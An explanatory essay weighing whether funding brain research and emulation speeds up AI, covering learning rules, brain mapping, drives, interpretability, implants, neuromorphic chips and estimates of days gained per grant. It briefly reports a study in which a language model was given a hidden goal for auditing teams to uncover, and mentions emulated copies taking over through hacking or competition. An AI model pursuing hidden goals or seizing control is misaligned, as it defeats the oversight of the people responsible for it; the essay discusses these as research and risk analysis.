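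Such an emulation could restart from the same snapshot repeatedly and leave written notes for its next run. Language models with fixed parameters do long tasks in much the same way. In the comments on the post, readers considered organising many short-lived copies of a person into a hierarchy to divide up a large problem. The post's author was very doubtful that copies lasting two minutes could do work important enough to protect the world from AI, and still doubtful about thirty minutes, but thought five or ten hours was plausible and a month was probably enough.

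These are guesses, but they illustrate why an emulation that can't learn would be much less useful. People can work for thirty minutes using little more than what they already know, but over a month of research they form new concepts, notice that an approach has failed and become better at the work. An emulation that does this has to learn, so its builders must have either found out how human learning works or trained a substitute. A fixed emulation would not give AI developers a learning rule, but it would lack most of the abilities that would make the emulated person worth waiting for.

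## Which kinds of brain research carry the most risk of speeding up AI?

Research on how synapses change during learning carries the most risk, because a learning rule is what AI developers could most easily reuse in a machine built differently from the brain. Mapping the brain's wiring carries much less risk, because a map mostly describes what one animal has learned or inherited. No kind of brain research has sped up AI much since 1990, so this ranking is based mainly on what each kind would reveal if it succeeded.

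The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, has held workshops on brain emulation and makes grants in the field. It says participants in past discussions worried that the neuroscience behind emulation might advance AGI without helping safety, but did not reach a consensus.

### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain

In 2023 Steven Byrnes argued that better maps of the brain's wiring would help AI safety more than they would help AI developers. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part includes the cortex and cerebellum, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reports his estimate that it makes up roughly 96% of the brain. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely determine its circuits, which set a person's drives. They make pain feel bad and eating feel good to a hungry person,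 and Byrnes thinks they also produce the social instincts behind friendship and morality.

Byrnes expects people to start building superhuman AI almost as soon as they understand how the cortex learns, so he wants researchers to understand the drives first. Otherwise developers would have a powerful learning machine and no idea how to make it compassionate. But he thinks nearly all neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning part. That part is probably also easier to understand, because the cortex looks much the same throughout, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small circuits that each do something different.

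Cheap connectomes would help correct this imbalance. A map of the cortex mostly shows the strengths that connections have reached after years of learning, like the parameters of a trained AI model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open language model, but can't learn from them how its developers trained it. Neuroscientists have also already written a huge amount about the structure of the cortex, so Byrnes expects more maps of it to add little. In the steering part, the wiring itself is much of what researchers want to know. They have traced some of its circuits in detail, such as those for hunger, because they are relevant to obesity, but have neglected many others. People would still have to interpret the maps and test their conclusions in living animals.

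Understanding the drives would also make emulation safer. If a team copied a person's cortex accurately but got the hypothalamus wrong, the emulation might be as clever as the person but lack the motives that made them trustworthy.

The promised safety benefit depends on future AI resembling a brain. Byrnes expects language models to stop improving before they become powerful enough to transform the world. He thinks that if he is wrong, AGI will come too soon for any other line of research to matter. Language models get their goals from text, human feedback and automatic checks, so a diagram of the hypothalamus would not obviously make them safer. But his other claim, that a map of the cortex would give developers little help, holds whichever kind of AI comes first.

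AI companies take an interest in connectomes. Google and Amazon help fund FlyWire, and Google helped map the male fly's nervous system. However, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* gives scientific and medical aims for this work, such as learning how animals perceive the world and how doctors might repair damaged nerves.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* treats connectomics, with little confidence, as a possible exception to its argument, because if brain maps do lead to emulations, they should help produce powerful partial emulations first.

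### Could enough maps reveal the learning rule?

Even a single map contains some evidence about learning. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues examined a tiny block of rat hippocampus and found places where one neuron's fibre made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. The two synapses in each pair were nearly the same size, although synapse size varied widely in general. This suggests that a synapse's size depends largely on the activity of the two neurons it connects, which is the same for both synapses in a pair.

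But very different learning rules would change two synapses between the same pair of neurons equally. Hebb's rule changes a synapse in proportion to xy, the product of the two neurons' activities. Backpropagation changes it in proportion to xe, where x is the sending neuron's activity and e measures how much the receiving neuron's input contributed to the final error. Both synapses share the same x, y and e, so their sizes can't show which rule the brain uses.

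Comparing many maps would reveal more. Researchers could train one group of mice on a task, leave another group untrained, and compare their synapses. Making a connectome means slicing up the brain, so they cannot map the same mouse before and after training, and ordinary differences between mice could hide the effect of training. In 2021 Daniel Witvliet and colleagues published maps of eight genetically identical worms of different ages. The maps showed how the wiring changes as a worm grows up, but not the rule by which a worm learns.

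Artificial networks provide a cleaner test, because researchers know which rule trained them. In 2020 Aran Nayebi, Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained networks, each with one of four rules, then tried to identify the rule from measurements taken during training. They could do so from either the connection strengths or the units' activity, but activity was more reliable when the measurements were noisy or incomplete. The researchers only had to choose among four known rules, which is much easier than discovering an unknown one.

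Maps that also record molecules would narrow the possibilities further. For example, a synapse with dopamine receptors may be able to adjust its strength in response to reward. A map of these receptors would show where this could happen, but not how much the strength would change or for how long.

The choice of microscope affects how much chemistry a brain map can include. According to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, visible light can distinguish many molecular labels. X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, could scan a brain much faster but would distinguish very few. A funder worried about revealing the brain's learning rules might therefore prefer X-rays. But Byrnes wants molecular labels in the hypothalamus to help explain the drives. Labelling the hypothalamus and brainstem in detail and the cortex only sparsely would keep most of the safety benefit and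 reveal less about learning.

Some map-makers hope their work will contribute to AI. E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation trying to make mouse connectomes cheap and routine, wants to learn how circuits store individual memories. It also suggests that connectomics might one day help to recreate curiosity and creativity in AI. There are also medical reasons to make many maps. Jain and Lichtman, in *From Pixels to Minds*, expect AI to find subtle "fingerprints" of neurological and psychiatric diseases in the brain's wiring.

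### Recording neurons while an animal learns

The risk of recording neural activity depends on what the animal is doing. If it is watching films, the recording mainly shows what its neurons respond to, and AI developers already have networks that recognise the same things. If it is learning, the recording may show how its synapses change.

In 2017 Katie Bittner and colleagues reported a learning rule from recordings of the mouse hippocampus. One long burst of activity in a neuron there strengthened the inputs that had been active within a few seconds before or after it. From then on, the neuron fired whenever the mouse returned to the place where the burst had happened. Earlier rules depended on timing differences of thousandths of a second and usually needed many repetitions.

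Eight years later, Yujie Wu and Wolfgang Maass showed that a simplified version of the rule lets an artificial network store a memory after a single exposure. The network's synapses needed only two strengths, which would suit low-power chips. An experiment on living animals therefore produced a rule that programmers can use for something AI does badly. No leading AI model is known to use it, so the finding has not yet made any AI capability arrive sooner.

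Combining recordings with wiring maps makes both more informative. The largest such dataset covers a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. According to McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2025), it maps more than half a billion synapses and includes recordings of activity from the same mouse. According to Princeton University (2025), the mouse was watching short video clips, so the dataset is better suited to studying vision than learning. The same methods would carry more risk if researchers used them on mice that had just learned a task.

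Better instruments help every kind of brain research, including the riskiest. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. Over a decade, that gives about 4 times as many neurons with electrodes and 76 times as many with imaging. They think enough funding could bring the doubling time for electrodes down to two years, which would give 32 times as many neurons in a decade. A funder who pays for better electrodes cannot control whether other laboratories use them to treat paralysis or to study how the cortex learns.

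### The circuits behind drives and social instincts

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of about 100 pages by Mineault and colleagues, evaluates seven ways neuroscience could make AI safer. The team prefers methods that would not greatly increase what AI can do. Several members work for organisations that fund or carry out this kind of research, including E11 Bio. The team acknowledges that people wage wars and favour their own groups, so it recommends copying only selected features of the brain.

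One of their proposals is close to Byrnes's: work out what the brain finds rewarding and give suitable rewards to AI. They suggest starting from dopamine, which seems to signal the temporal-difference error. Rearranging the formula for that error gives the reward:

r(t) = δ(t) − γV(t+1) + V(t).

But researchers would also need to know the animal's predictions, V. When a monkey receives juice that it fully expected, the error δ is zero whether the juice is worth 1 or 5. Researchers therefore can't work out the reward from dopamine recordings alone, and would have to combine them with behaviour or with maps of the circuits that calculate the reward.

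Human rewards are also more complicated than juice: they come from many drives, change over a lifetime, and some fade once a person has had enough. Mineault and colleagues think this fading could be useful in AI, because a system whose reward shrinks as it gets more of something has less reason to pursue one goal without limit. Animals can also acquire new rewards. A young songbird memorises its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons later fire more when its own singing sounds better than expected. People might learn moral standards in a similar way, but nobody has shown this.

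Research on social drives has advanced since the roadmap appeared. In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues described neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that become active when a mouse is isolated, and others that become active when it rejoins its companions. Together these neurons make the need for company work somewhat like hunger. This is the kind of circuit Byrnes wants to understand, although wanting company is very different from caring about others.

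A reward does not by itself make a machine better at learning, so finding out what the brain rewards should help AI developers less than finding a learning rule would. Curiosity is an exception. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues rewarded a game-playing program for reaching situations it could not predict, which made it explore much better. Studying the circuits for curiosity could therefore make AI more capable, while studying those for affection or parental care is more likely to affect its goals.

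### Robust vision and interpretability

Another proposal in the roadmap is to use brain recordings to make AI harder to fool. An attacker can alter a photograph of a chihuahua so that a network labels it a microwave, even though no person would notice the change. People rarely make such mistakes, so a network that encodes pictures as a brain does might not make them either. Researchers would train the network both to give the right answer and to match recorded brain activity.

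Mineault and colleagues tested the idea with a robust artificial network in place of the brain. With the smallest training set, an ordinary student network got 45% of deliberately altered examples right, and one that also matched the robust network's internal activity got 62%. But a network trained directly on altered examples, the standard engineering defence, got 68%. Combining the two methods added at most 1 percentage point. In a second test, on small photographs, the benefit of matching activity shrank and then disappeared as the researchers added noise to the activity, and real brain recordings are noisy.

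People's judgements can make vision networks more robust without any brain recordings. In 2025 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures to train networks to organise pictures similarly to how people do. These networks did better on unfamiliar images. Either method could also make AI more capable, because a network that copes with unfamiliar images is more useful. In the roadmap's own test, matching internal activity improved accuracy on unaltered examples too.

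Neuroscience has contributed more to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a network trained to represent natural images with only a few active units at a time develops detectors similar to simple cells in the visual cortex. AI researchers now use a related method, the sparse autoencoder, to separate a language model's activity into features that people can name. Strengthening one such feature in Anthropic's Claude made the model keep bringing conversations back to the Golden Gate Bridge.

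Results since the roadmap have been mixed. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, some with the help of sparse autoencoders. The team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. That year, Google DeepMind researchers found that a simpler method detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and they reduced their work on them.

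Interpretability may help developers improve their models as well as check them, but it needs hardly any new brain data. Mineault and colleagues concede that AI researchers may already have absorbed much of what neuroscience can teach them about interpretability. The value of interpretability is therefore a weak reason to fund brain research, though it is a good reason to fund interpretability itself.

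### Brain-computer interfaces

Most work on brain-computer interfaces aims to help patients. In The Transmitter's *Building brain-computer interfaces at a neurotech company* (2026), Spencer Kellis discusses implants that help people with brain and spinal cord conditions communicate and move. Software can learn which patterns of brain activity go with which intended words or movements without anyone knowing how the brain chose the words.

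Some supporters have the larger ambition of letting people keep pace with AI. Elon Musk has given this as a reason for founding the implant company Neuralink. Decoding a patient's speech does not achieve it. In the roadmap's survey, the fastest speech implant transmitted about 13 bits per second. Ordinary speech carries about 39, so a healthy person would communicate faster by talking. Mineault and colleagues also cite an estimate that many kinds of human behaviour run at no more than about 10 bits per second. If that limit reflects how fast people think, a faster connection would not remove it.

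An interface that extended a person's thinking would have to send information into the brain in a form that neurons could use. One commenter on *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks such interfaces are unlikely to arrive before AGI. The commenter cites no sources, but the number of neurons that electrodes can record has grown slowly, which supports this view.

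AI developers could use recordings from brain-computer interfaces as training data. Mineault and colleagues suggest that brain activity might show how a person reached a decision, which would help with moral judgements that people find hard to explain. They report one attempt to train language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions. It had no effect, possibly because there was too little data.

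Brain implants will not produce much data soon. At 10 bits per second, an hour of use yields 4.5 kilobytes, about as much as two pages of text. If 10,000 people used implants for eight hours a day, far more than do so now, they would produce about 130 gigabytes in a year. That is around 0.2% of the text used to train Llama 3.1, if each token is four bytes. The raw recordings would be much larger, but they would be useful only if they contained information that developers couldn't get more cheaply by asking people questions.

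Interface companies may contribute more to AI through their staff and instruments. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that Thomas Reardon led work on Meta's Neural Band, a wristband for controlling devices, before starting Flourish, and that Google's venture capital arm agreed to invest in Flourish.

### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of neurons. Their units communicate through brief spikes and do little between spikes, and the chips store information close to where they process it. They could speed up AI by making computation cheaper, but they don't give developers a new learning rule. Engineers can build them using decades-old neuroscience, so new brain research contributes little to them.

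Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) say that such chips could cut energy use by orders of magnitude. They also list unsolved problems, including inconsistent components, immature software and the difficulty of training and enlarging the networks.

Measured gains on language models have been smaller. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's Loihi 2 chip. In preliminary results, it produced text up to three times as fast as comparable transformers on a small Nvidia chip and used half the energy. They had redesigned the model to avoid the multiplications that transformers rely on, so the chip accounts for only part of the gains. The Nvidia chip was also made for portable devices, not for data centres, where developers run models thousands of times larger.

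Brain-inspired software can also run on conventional graphics chips. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences introduced SpikingBrain, a family of language models that run on these chips and whose units imitate spikes. Given a text of four million tokens, the smaller model started its answer more than 100 times sooner than a standard transformer. But most of the speed came from a form of attention that needs less computation, which engineers had developed without copying spikes.

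Electricity is only a small part of the cost of training a leading model, so even large energy savings might not speed up AI much. Neuromorphic chips might make emulations cheaper to run, but they wouldn't make emulations or AI more trustworthy.

### How the kinds of research compare

The table ranks kinds of research from most to least risky, for projects of similar size. The ranking is a judgement, because the evidence for every row is thin. Research on learning rules comes first despite its poor record, because one success could matter more than many small gains elsewhere.

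| Research | Main channel to AI | Evidence that it speeds up AI | Possible benefit for safety or emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rules | A procedure that developers can program | Weak: small models use some rules from the brain, but leading models rely on backpropagation | Essential for an emulation that can learn |
| Recording activity during learning | Data that reveal learning rules | Weak: researchers can identify known rules in artificial networks | Shows whether an emulation learns as the animal does |
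| Neuromorphic chips | Cheaper computation | Moderate for small models, weak for the largest | Cheaper emulations; little benefit for safety |
| Wiring maps with molecules or activity | Clues about learning rules | Very weak: no useful rule has come from one | Better emulations; could explain the drives |
| Drives and social instincts | New rewards, especially curiosity | Weak: curiosity helps game-playing programs, but engineers can program it without brain data | Possibly large if future AI resembles a brain |
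| Brain-computer interfaces | Training data, skilled staff and better electrodes | Very weak: little data, and no gain in the one test on moral decisions | Helps patients; unlikely to let people keep pace with AI |
| Wiring maps alone | Network layouts to copy | Weak: gains only in small networks | Necessary for emulation; some help in understanding the drives |

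## How much sooner would AI arrive because of a grant to brain research?

A typical grant of $100 million would probably make AI arrive a few hours to a few days sooner. A grant for research on learning rules could speed it up more, perhaps by weeks if AI turns out to need a discovery about the brain.

These figures build on the most detailed public estimate, from an appendix to the 2026 LessWrong essay that tallies the twenty innovations. The essay's author produced the appendix with Claude's help and calls its estimates rough. The multiplication is correct, but one label contradicts the reasoning, and the essay uses three different figures for global spending on basic neuroscience.

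### The essay's calculation

Nobody knows the probabilities needed to trace a grant's effect from the money to a finding, then to a principle, and then to its adoption in AI. The essay instead assumes that the grant will help AI about as much per dollar as other neuroscience does. It multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress (F₁) by the size of the grant relative to one year's spending on relevant neuroscience (F₂). Relevant neuroscience means basic research on how brains compute, including recording, mapping and modelling them. This excludes most of the roughly $30 billion the world spends on neuroscience each year, which goes mainly to work on diseases.

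| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress (F₁) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant spending (F₂) | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Product, as a share of a year | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| Time gained | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The central estimate comes to about 18 hours.

It may seem odd that the calculation doesn't ask when AGI will arrive. Suppose that AGI is T years away and that relevant neuroscience receives S dollars in each of those years. If neuroscience supplies a share F₁ of the progress, it contributes the equivalent of F₁ × T years. A grant of G dollars makes up G/(S × T) of the spending over the whole period, so its part of that contribution is

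F₁ × T × G/(S × T) = F₁ × G/S.

The grant would make AGI arrive 18 hours sooner whether AGI is 5 years away or 20, because T, the time until AGI, cancels out of the calculation. A longer wait leaves more AI progress for neuroscience to contribute to, but it also makes the grant a smaller share of total neuroscience funding.

The appendix explains this, but its table labels the result "per year of AI timeline". If AGI were ten years away, a reader who took the label literally would multiply by ten and get eight days instead of 18 hours.

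The cancellation also depends on findings reaching AI developers in time. Eight years passed between the discovery of a fast learning rule in the mouse hippocampus and its use in a small artificial memory network. The essay's author expects AGI within about five to ten years, so a grant for similarly slow research might not make it arrive any sooner.

### Where the 3% comes from

The 3% is an average over very different possibilities. The essay's author thinks the single most likely value is zero.

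The 3% figure is based partly on history. The essay puts neuroscience's share at 20% over the whole history of deep learning, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. It doesn't show how it got these numbers, but counting each weak connection in the tally as 0.4 of a strong one gives figures close to them, with 20% overall, 6% since 2011 and zero since 2021. How much sooner AI would arrive depends heavily on the period used. With the 20% share, the same grant would bring AI forward by five days.

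Counting innovations is also better for assigning credit than for estimating how much time neuroscience saved. For example, convolutional networks count fully as a contribution from neuroscience, even if engineers would have designed them a few years later anyway.

The essay estimates that the world spends $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research and development, and $2 billion to $4 billion on neuroscience relevant to computation. By those figures, neuroscience spending is 1% to 4% of AI spending, although the essay says 2% or less. It argues that if neuroscience contributed much more than its share of spending, AI companies would be making an expensive mistake by not putting tens of billions of dollars into it.

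The essay concedes that companies may neglect research that takes a long time to pay off. A bigger problem with the argument is that companies can read published neuroscience for free. They also pay almost nothing for research in calculus, though they couldn't train models without calculus.

Still, the comparison with AI spending provides a useful check. Let A be annual spending on AI research and development. If neuroscience's share of progress equals its spending relative to AI's, then F₁ = S/A, and

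F₁ × G/S = S/A × G/S = G/A.

In that case, a dollar of brain research speeds up AI as much as an average dollar of AI research, and $100 million makes AI arrive four to nine hours sooner. The central estimate of 18 hours implies that brain research speeds up AI two to four times as much per dollar as AI research does. That looks high given neuroscience's recent record, but it is possible, because the next dollar may achieve more in a small field than in one that already spends over $100 billion a year.

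### How much does the world spend on relevant neuroscience?

The essay's main text puts global funding for basic neuroscience at $0.5 billion a year. This figure comes from *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, which describes it as an average over the past twenty years and gives no source. In a footnote, the essay's author reports that Claude doubted the figure and thought $2 billion to $4 billion more reasonable. The appendix uses that range to estimate neuroscience's share of AI progress, but uses $1 billion to $2 billion to estimate the grant's share of spending.

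American budgets suggest that $0.5 billion is too low. *Establishing a baseline* (Mesa, 2025) found that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, awarded $10.5 billion for neuroscience in 2024, up from $4.2 billion in 2008. Much of that paid for research on disease. But the agency's BRAIN Initiative, which develops tools for studying the brain and funds research on how its circuits work, had a budget of about $680 million in 2023, more than the supposed average for the whole world.

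Spending is much smaller under a narrower definition. Bader, Bingham and colleagues calculate in *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience* (2025) that the initiative's programmes on brain circuits spent about $1 billion over ten years, of which only $65 million went to a programme for new theories, models and mathematical methods. A $100 million grant would roughly equal the circuit programmes' average annual spending and exceed the theory programme's spending over the whole decade.

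That doesn't make the grant ten times as dangerous, because F₁ and S have to cover the same research. Anyone who counts only a narrow field's spending must also count only that field's influence on AI. The table shows how much sooner AI would arrive because of a $100 million grant if the research in each row supplied 3% of AI progress.

| Spending counted | Dollars a year | Grant as a share | Time gained |
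|---|---:|---:|---:|
| World total in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* | 0.5 billion | 20% | 2.2 days |
| Lowest figure in the essay's appendix | 1 billion | 10% | 1.1 days |
| Middle of the essay's figures | 2 billion | 5% | 13 hours |
| Highest figure in the essay's appendix | 4 billion | 2.5% | 7 hours |
| All NIH neuroscience in 2024, according to Mesa | 10.5 billion | 1% | 2.5 hours |

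Using $4 billion instead of $1 billion changes the estimate of how much sooner AI would arrive by a factor of four, which is less than the uncertainty about neuroscience's share of progress.

Government budgets can change by more than the grant's $100 million. Mesa reports that the BRAIN Initiative's funding fell to $321 million in 2025, about $360 million less than in 2023. By the essay's central figures, each year at the lower level would delay AI by almost three days if all the missing money would have gone to relevant research. If the grant would be a serious danger because it speeds up AI, then by the same reasoning the cut would improve safety by more than three times as much.

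### The next $100 million may not be average

Dividing neuroscience's influence by its spending gives the average effect of a dollar, but a funder needs to know the effect of the next $100 million. The essay calls F₁ a "marginal contribution", meaning the effect of a little more research, although its evidence from past innovations is about the average effect.

Additional funding usually produces less per dollar than average, because funders tend to support the most promising projects first. For example, if useful findings grew with the square root of spending, a small increase in spending would produce half as many findings per dollar as the average, and the central estimate would fall to nine hours. It would fall further if the grant replaced money that another funder would have provided.

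A grant for emulation research might have an unusually large effect because so few people do this work. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, everyone who focuses specifically on emulation could fit in one workshop room, so any funder could have an "outsized impact". But such a grant could have an outsized impact on AI too. Supporters who expect a large effect only on emulation need to explain why the findings would help emulation so much more than AI.

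The best explanation is what the money would buy. For $100 million or more, the same summary suggests building an emulation of an insect brain or mapping the first whole mouse brain. Models of fly brains haven't given AI developers anything they use, and a wiring map doesn't contain a learning rule. However, the summary's projects costing about $10 million include exploratory technology for studying plasticity, the way synapses change.

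The topic of a grant could therefore matter more than its size. Suppose research on learning rules receives 10% of relevant spending but accounts for half of neuroscience's influence on AI. Each dollar spent on it then has five times the average effect. A $100 million grant for learning rules would bring AI about four days sooner, and a $10 million grant would bring it nine hours sooner, half the effect of an average $100 million grant. If brain mapping received 20% of the spending and accounted for 4% of the influence, a $100 million grant for mapping would bring AI less than four hours sooner.

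### If AI needs a breakthrough from the brain

All these figures treat neuroscience as a source of small, steady contributions. The essay also considers the possibility that AI is missing something fundamental, that progress will stall without it, and that studying brains is the fastest way to find it. It supposes a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years. On average that gains one year per decade, so neuroscience's share of AI progress is 10%. With the same 7% for the grant's share of spending, the result is

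0.10 × 0.07 = 0.007 years, or about 2.6 days.

The outcomes behind the average are uneven. If the grant pays for 7% of a year's research, it pays for 0.7% of a decade's. Multiplying that by the 20% chance gives the grant about a one in 700 chance of making AI arrive five years sooner, and otherwise it makes no difference.

The essay calls a 20% chance generous. Byrnes, who doubts that language models can match the cortex's way of learning, would presumably think it too low. The next table applies larger shares to an average $100 million grant and to one for research on learning rules, which is assumed to have five times the average effect.

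| Assumption about neuroscience | Share of AI progress | Average grant | Grant for learning rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The essay's central estimate | 3% | 0.8 days | 4 days |
| 20% chance per decade of gaining five years | 10% | 2.6 days | 13 days |
| 50% chance per decade of gaining five years | 25% | 6 days | 32 days |
| All progress in AI depends on brain research | 100% | 26 days | 4 months |

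The record rules out the last row, but the row gives an upper limit for an average grant. Even if every advance in AI had to wait for brain research, such a grant would supply 7% of a year's research, so AI would arrive only 7% of a year sooner. To make AI arrive months sooner, a grant has to be much better than average at producing what AI needs.

The five-year gain is also uncertain. If AI researchers would find an equally good method on their own one year after the neuroscientists, the discovery brings AI forward by one year instead of five, and the estimate for an average grant falls from 2.6 days to about half a day.

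### What the calculation leaves out

Averaging over outcomes makes sense only if the harm grows in proportion to the time lost. Losing 18 hours probably wouldn't stop anyone from finishing important safety work, but losing five years could. If five lost years are more than five times as bad as one, the average understates the danger of a grant with a small chance of producing a breakthrough.

Success could also attract more money. If a $100 million project had a 10% chance of persuading others to invest $1 billion in similar work, the expected extra spending would be $100 million, which would double the central estimate to a day and a half. A project might attract this money without finding anything AI developers could use, because investors may respond to an impressive demonstration.

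A grant may also delay AI, though probably only slightly, by hiring people who would otherwise have worked on it. If $10 million of the grant paid people who would have done an equal amount of work at AI companies, a field that spends about $150 billion a year would be delayed by 35 minutes. The companies could shorten this delay by hiring replacements. The delay would be longer if the grant attracted a few exceptional researchers, but some of the people it trained might later join AI companies.

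Private money has changed the situation more than the grant has. Investors put $500 million, five times the size of the grant, into Flourish, the startup looking for the brain's core algorithm. Deutscher names Alphabet's investment arm GV and Lux Capital among them, and says the company is reportedly in talks with a chipmaker about a processor for its model. Both investors also backed Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory that wants to train AI with less data and computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that the laboratory raised $1 billion in October 2026, after $180 million in January, and has no product yet. Co-founder Asher Spector expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of chips and data.

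Together the two companies have raised almost 17 times the amount of the grant. If they find a more efficient way for AI to learn before publicly funded neuroscientists do, the grant's findings will add little. Flapping Airplanes might do so without any new brain research, since part of its work is writing better software for Nvidia's chips.

But Flourish could also make the grant's findings more dangerous. In the past, years might have passed before an AI developer tried a learning rule published in a neuroscience journal. Flourish has the money and a reason to try it immediately, and its laboratory could check whether the rule is real. So Flourish makes it less likely that public research will discover a rule first, but more likely that the rule will be used if it does.

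The essay's formula doesn't show which effect is larger. If Flourish spends its money over five years, it adds $100 million a year to relevant research, and the grant's share of spending falls from 7% to 6.5%. If that spending also increases neuroscience's influence on AI in proportion, the two changes cancel and the grant speeds up AI's arrival by as much as before.

### What a funder can conclude

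For an average grant, the danger of speeding up AI is small enough that a modest benefit would outweigh it. Suppose that AI arriving a year earlier would raise the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. AI arriving 18 hours earlier would then raise it by about 0.004 points. If a timely emulation would lower the risk by 20 points, as in the earlier example, the grant does good on balance if it raises the chance of such an emulation by more than about 1 in 4,800.

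A grant for research on learning rules has to achieve more to be worthwhile. Under the essay's breakthrough assumptions, it makes AI arrive 13 days sooner, so it has to raise the chance by about 1 in 290. An emulation programme would eventually need this research, because an emulated person who can't learn would be of limited use, but it could leave it until last. A funder could pay for maps and insect models first and decide about learning rules later, when it will be clearer whether Flourish has found anything and whether AI still needs it.

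These thresholds don't show that the average grant is worth making. A project that speeds up AI by less than a day can still waste $100 million if it has almost no chance of producing an emulation in time.

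## Should brain emulation come before advanced AI, and could it?

Emulated people could make the arrival of advanced AI safer if they were accurate copies of trustworthy individuals. But emulation is very unlikely to come first. Max Schons, who led a recent review of the field, optimistically expects a human emulation by the late 2040s, while recent forecasts of AGI run from 2027 to about 2040. The order could realistically change only if AI progress stalled or governments paused it for a long time.

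### Why emulated people might be safer

Supporters of developing emulation first mainly hope that an emulation would keep the motives of the person scanned. Programmers who build AI from scratch have to give it acceptable goals and then find out whether they succeeded.

80,000 Hours adds that emulation should arrive more predictably than other kinds of AI. Researchers will very likely emulate a roundworm before they emulate a person, so society would have some warning. But it isn't clear that human motives would survive the move to a strange digital environment, and people can be selfish and cruel to begin with.

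Supporters of brain emulation on the Effective Altruism Forum have suggested three ways it could reduce the risks from AI. Emulated people could check an AI system's decisions more cheaply than biological people can. They could also do much of the work that companies want AI for, which would weaken the incentive to build it. Finally, a society with digital people would have to police large computers strictly to stop criminals from running stolen copies of people, which would make it harder to run a dangerous AI unnoticed. All three suggestions require emulations to be cheap and numerous.

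The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Salamon says that emulated people would think faster on faster computers, so the computers would hardly seem to improve to them, and they would find it easier to keep track of the AI programs they were testing. A project could also restart an emulated person from the same saved state many times to learn how that person behaves before trusting them with an important job.

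### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

Emulation would not end AI research. Salamon points out that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that even if people handled the arrival of emulation safely, they would still face a second transition, to AI, which he considered ultimately more powerful.

A simple calculation shows what emulations would have to achieve. Let r be the chance that AI leads to catastrophe if it arrives without emulations, w the chance that the arrival of emulations does so, and r′ the chance that AI does so when emulated people are there to help. Emulation first is safer only if

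(1 − w)(1 − r′) > 1 − r.

Suppose that r, the risk from AI without emulation first, is 20%. If emulations carry a 5% risk of their own, they lower the total risk only if they reduce the risk from AI to below 15.8%. If they carry a 10% risk, they have to reduce it to below 11.1%, a cut of almost half. Eth considered both transitions and still preferred emulation to come before de novo AI.

The risk from emulation itself comes largely from copying and speed. Once one emulation works, its owner can run as many copies as the available computers can hold. Salamon warns that copies of a single person could take over through economic competition or hacking. A dictator could save an emulated official's mind at its most loyal and restart that version whenever the official began to have doubts. Emulated people might try to make themselves more intelligent by testing random changes to their brains and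 keeping the ones that work, but those changes could also alter their values.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its impact more gradual. Computers have become much faster since 2014, so part of this benefit is already gone. Eckersley and Sandberg also argue, more tentatively, for scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since that would increase the number of emulations at the start.

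Computer security matters as much in Eckersley and Sandberg's account. Emulation looks comparatively safe if the owners of computers can control who uses them, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. They tentatively recommend open research and free software, assuming people can keep the computers secure. A funder who wants to keep the brain's learning rules from AI developers would have to keep both closed.

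### Imperfect copies

An emulation keeps a person's motives only if it is accurate. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation, which may produce the same behaviour for different reasons. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

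Small errors in an emulation could change a personality. The 2026 LessWrong essay that estimated the effect of a grant in days points out that common antidepressants change how people process emotions, and that changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. A slightly wrong learning rule might act like a drug that the emulated person could never stop taking. The person might seem normal in a short test but change over months, and the essay's author thinks they could end up "effectively drunk or insane".

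The first emulations may not be copies of particular people. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, because they won't get enough from one, and so to produce a generic brain without any individual's memories and personality. This weakens the safety case considerably, because people might trust a copy of a colleague they have known for twenty years, but they would have no such history with a generic brain.

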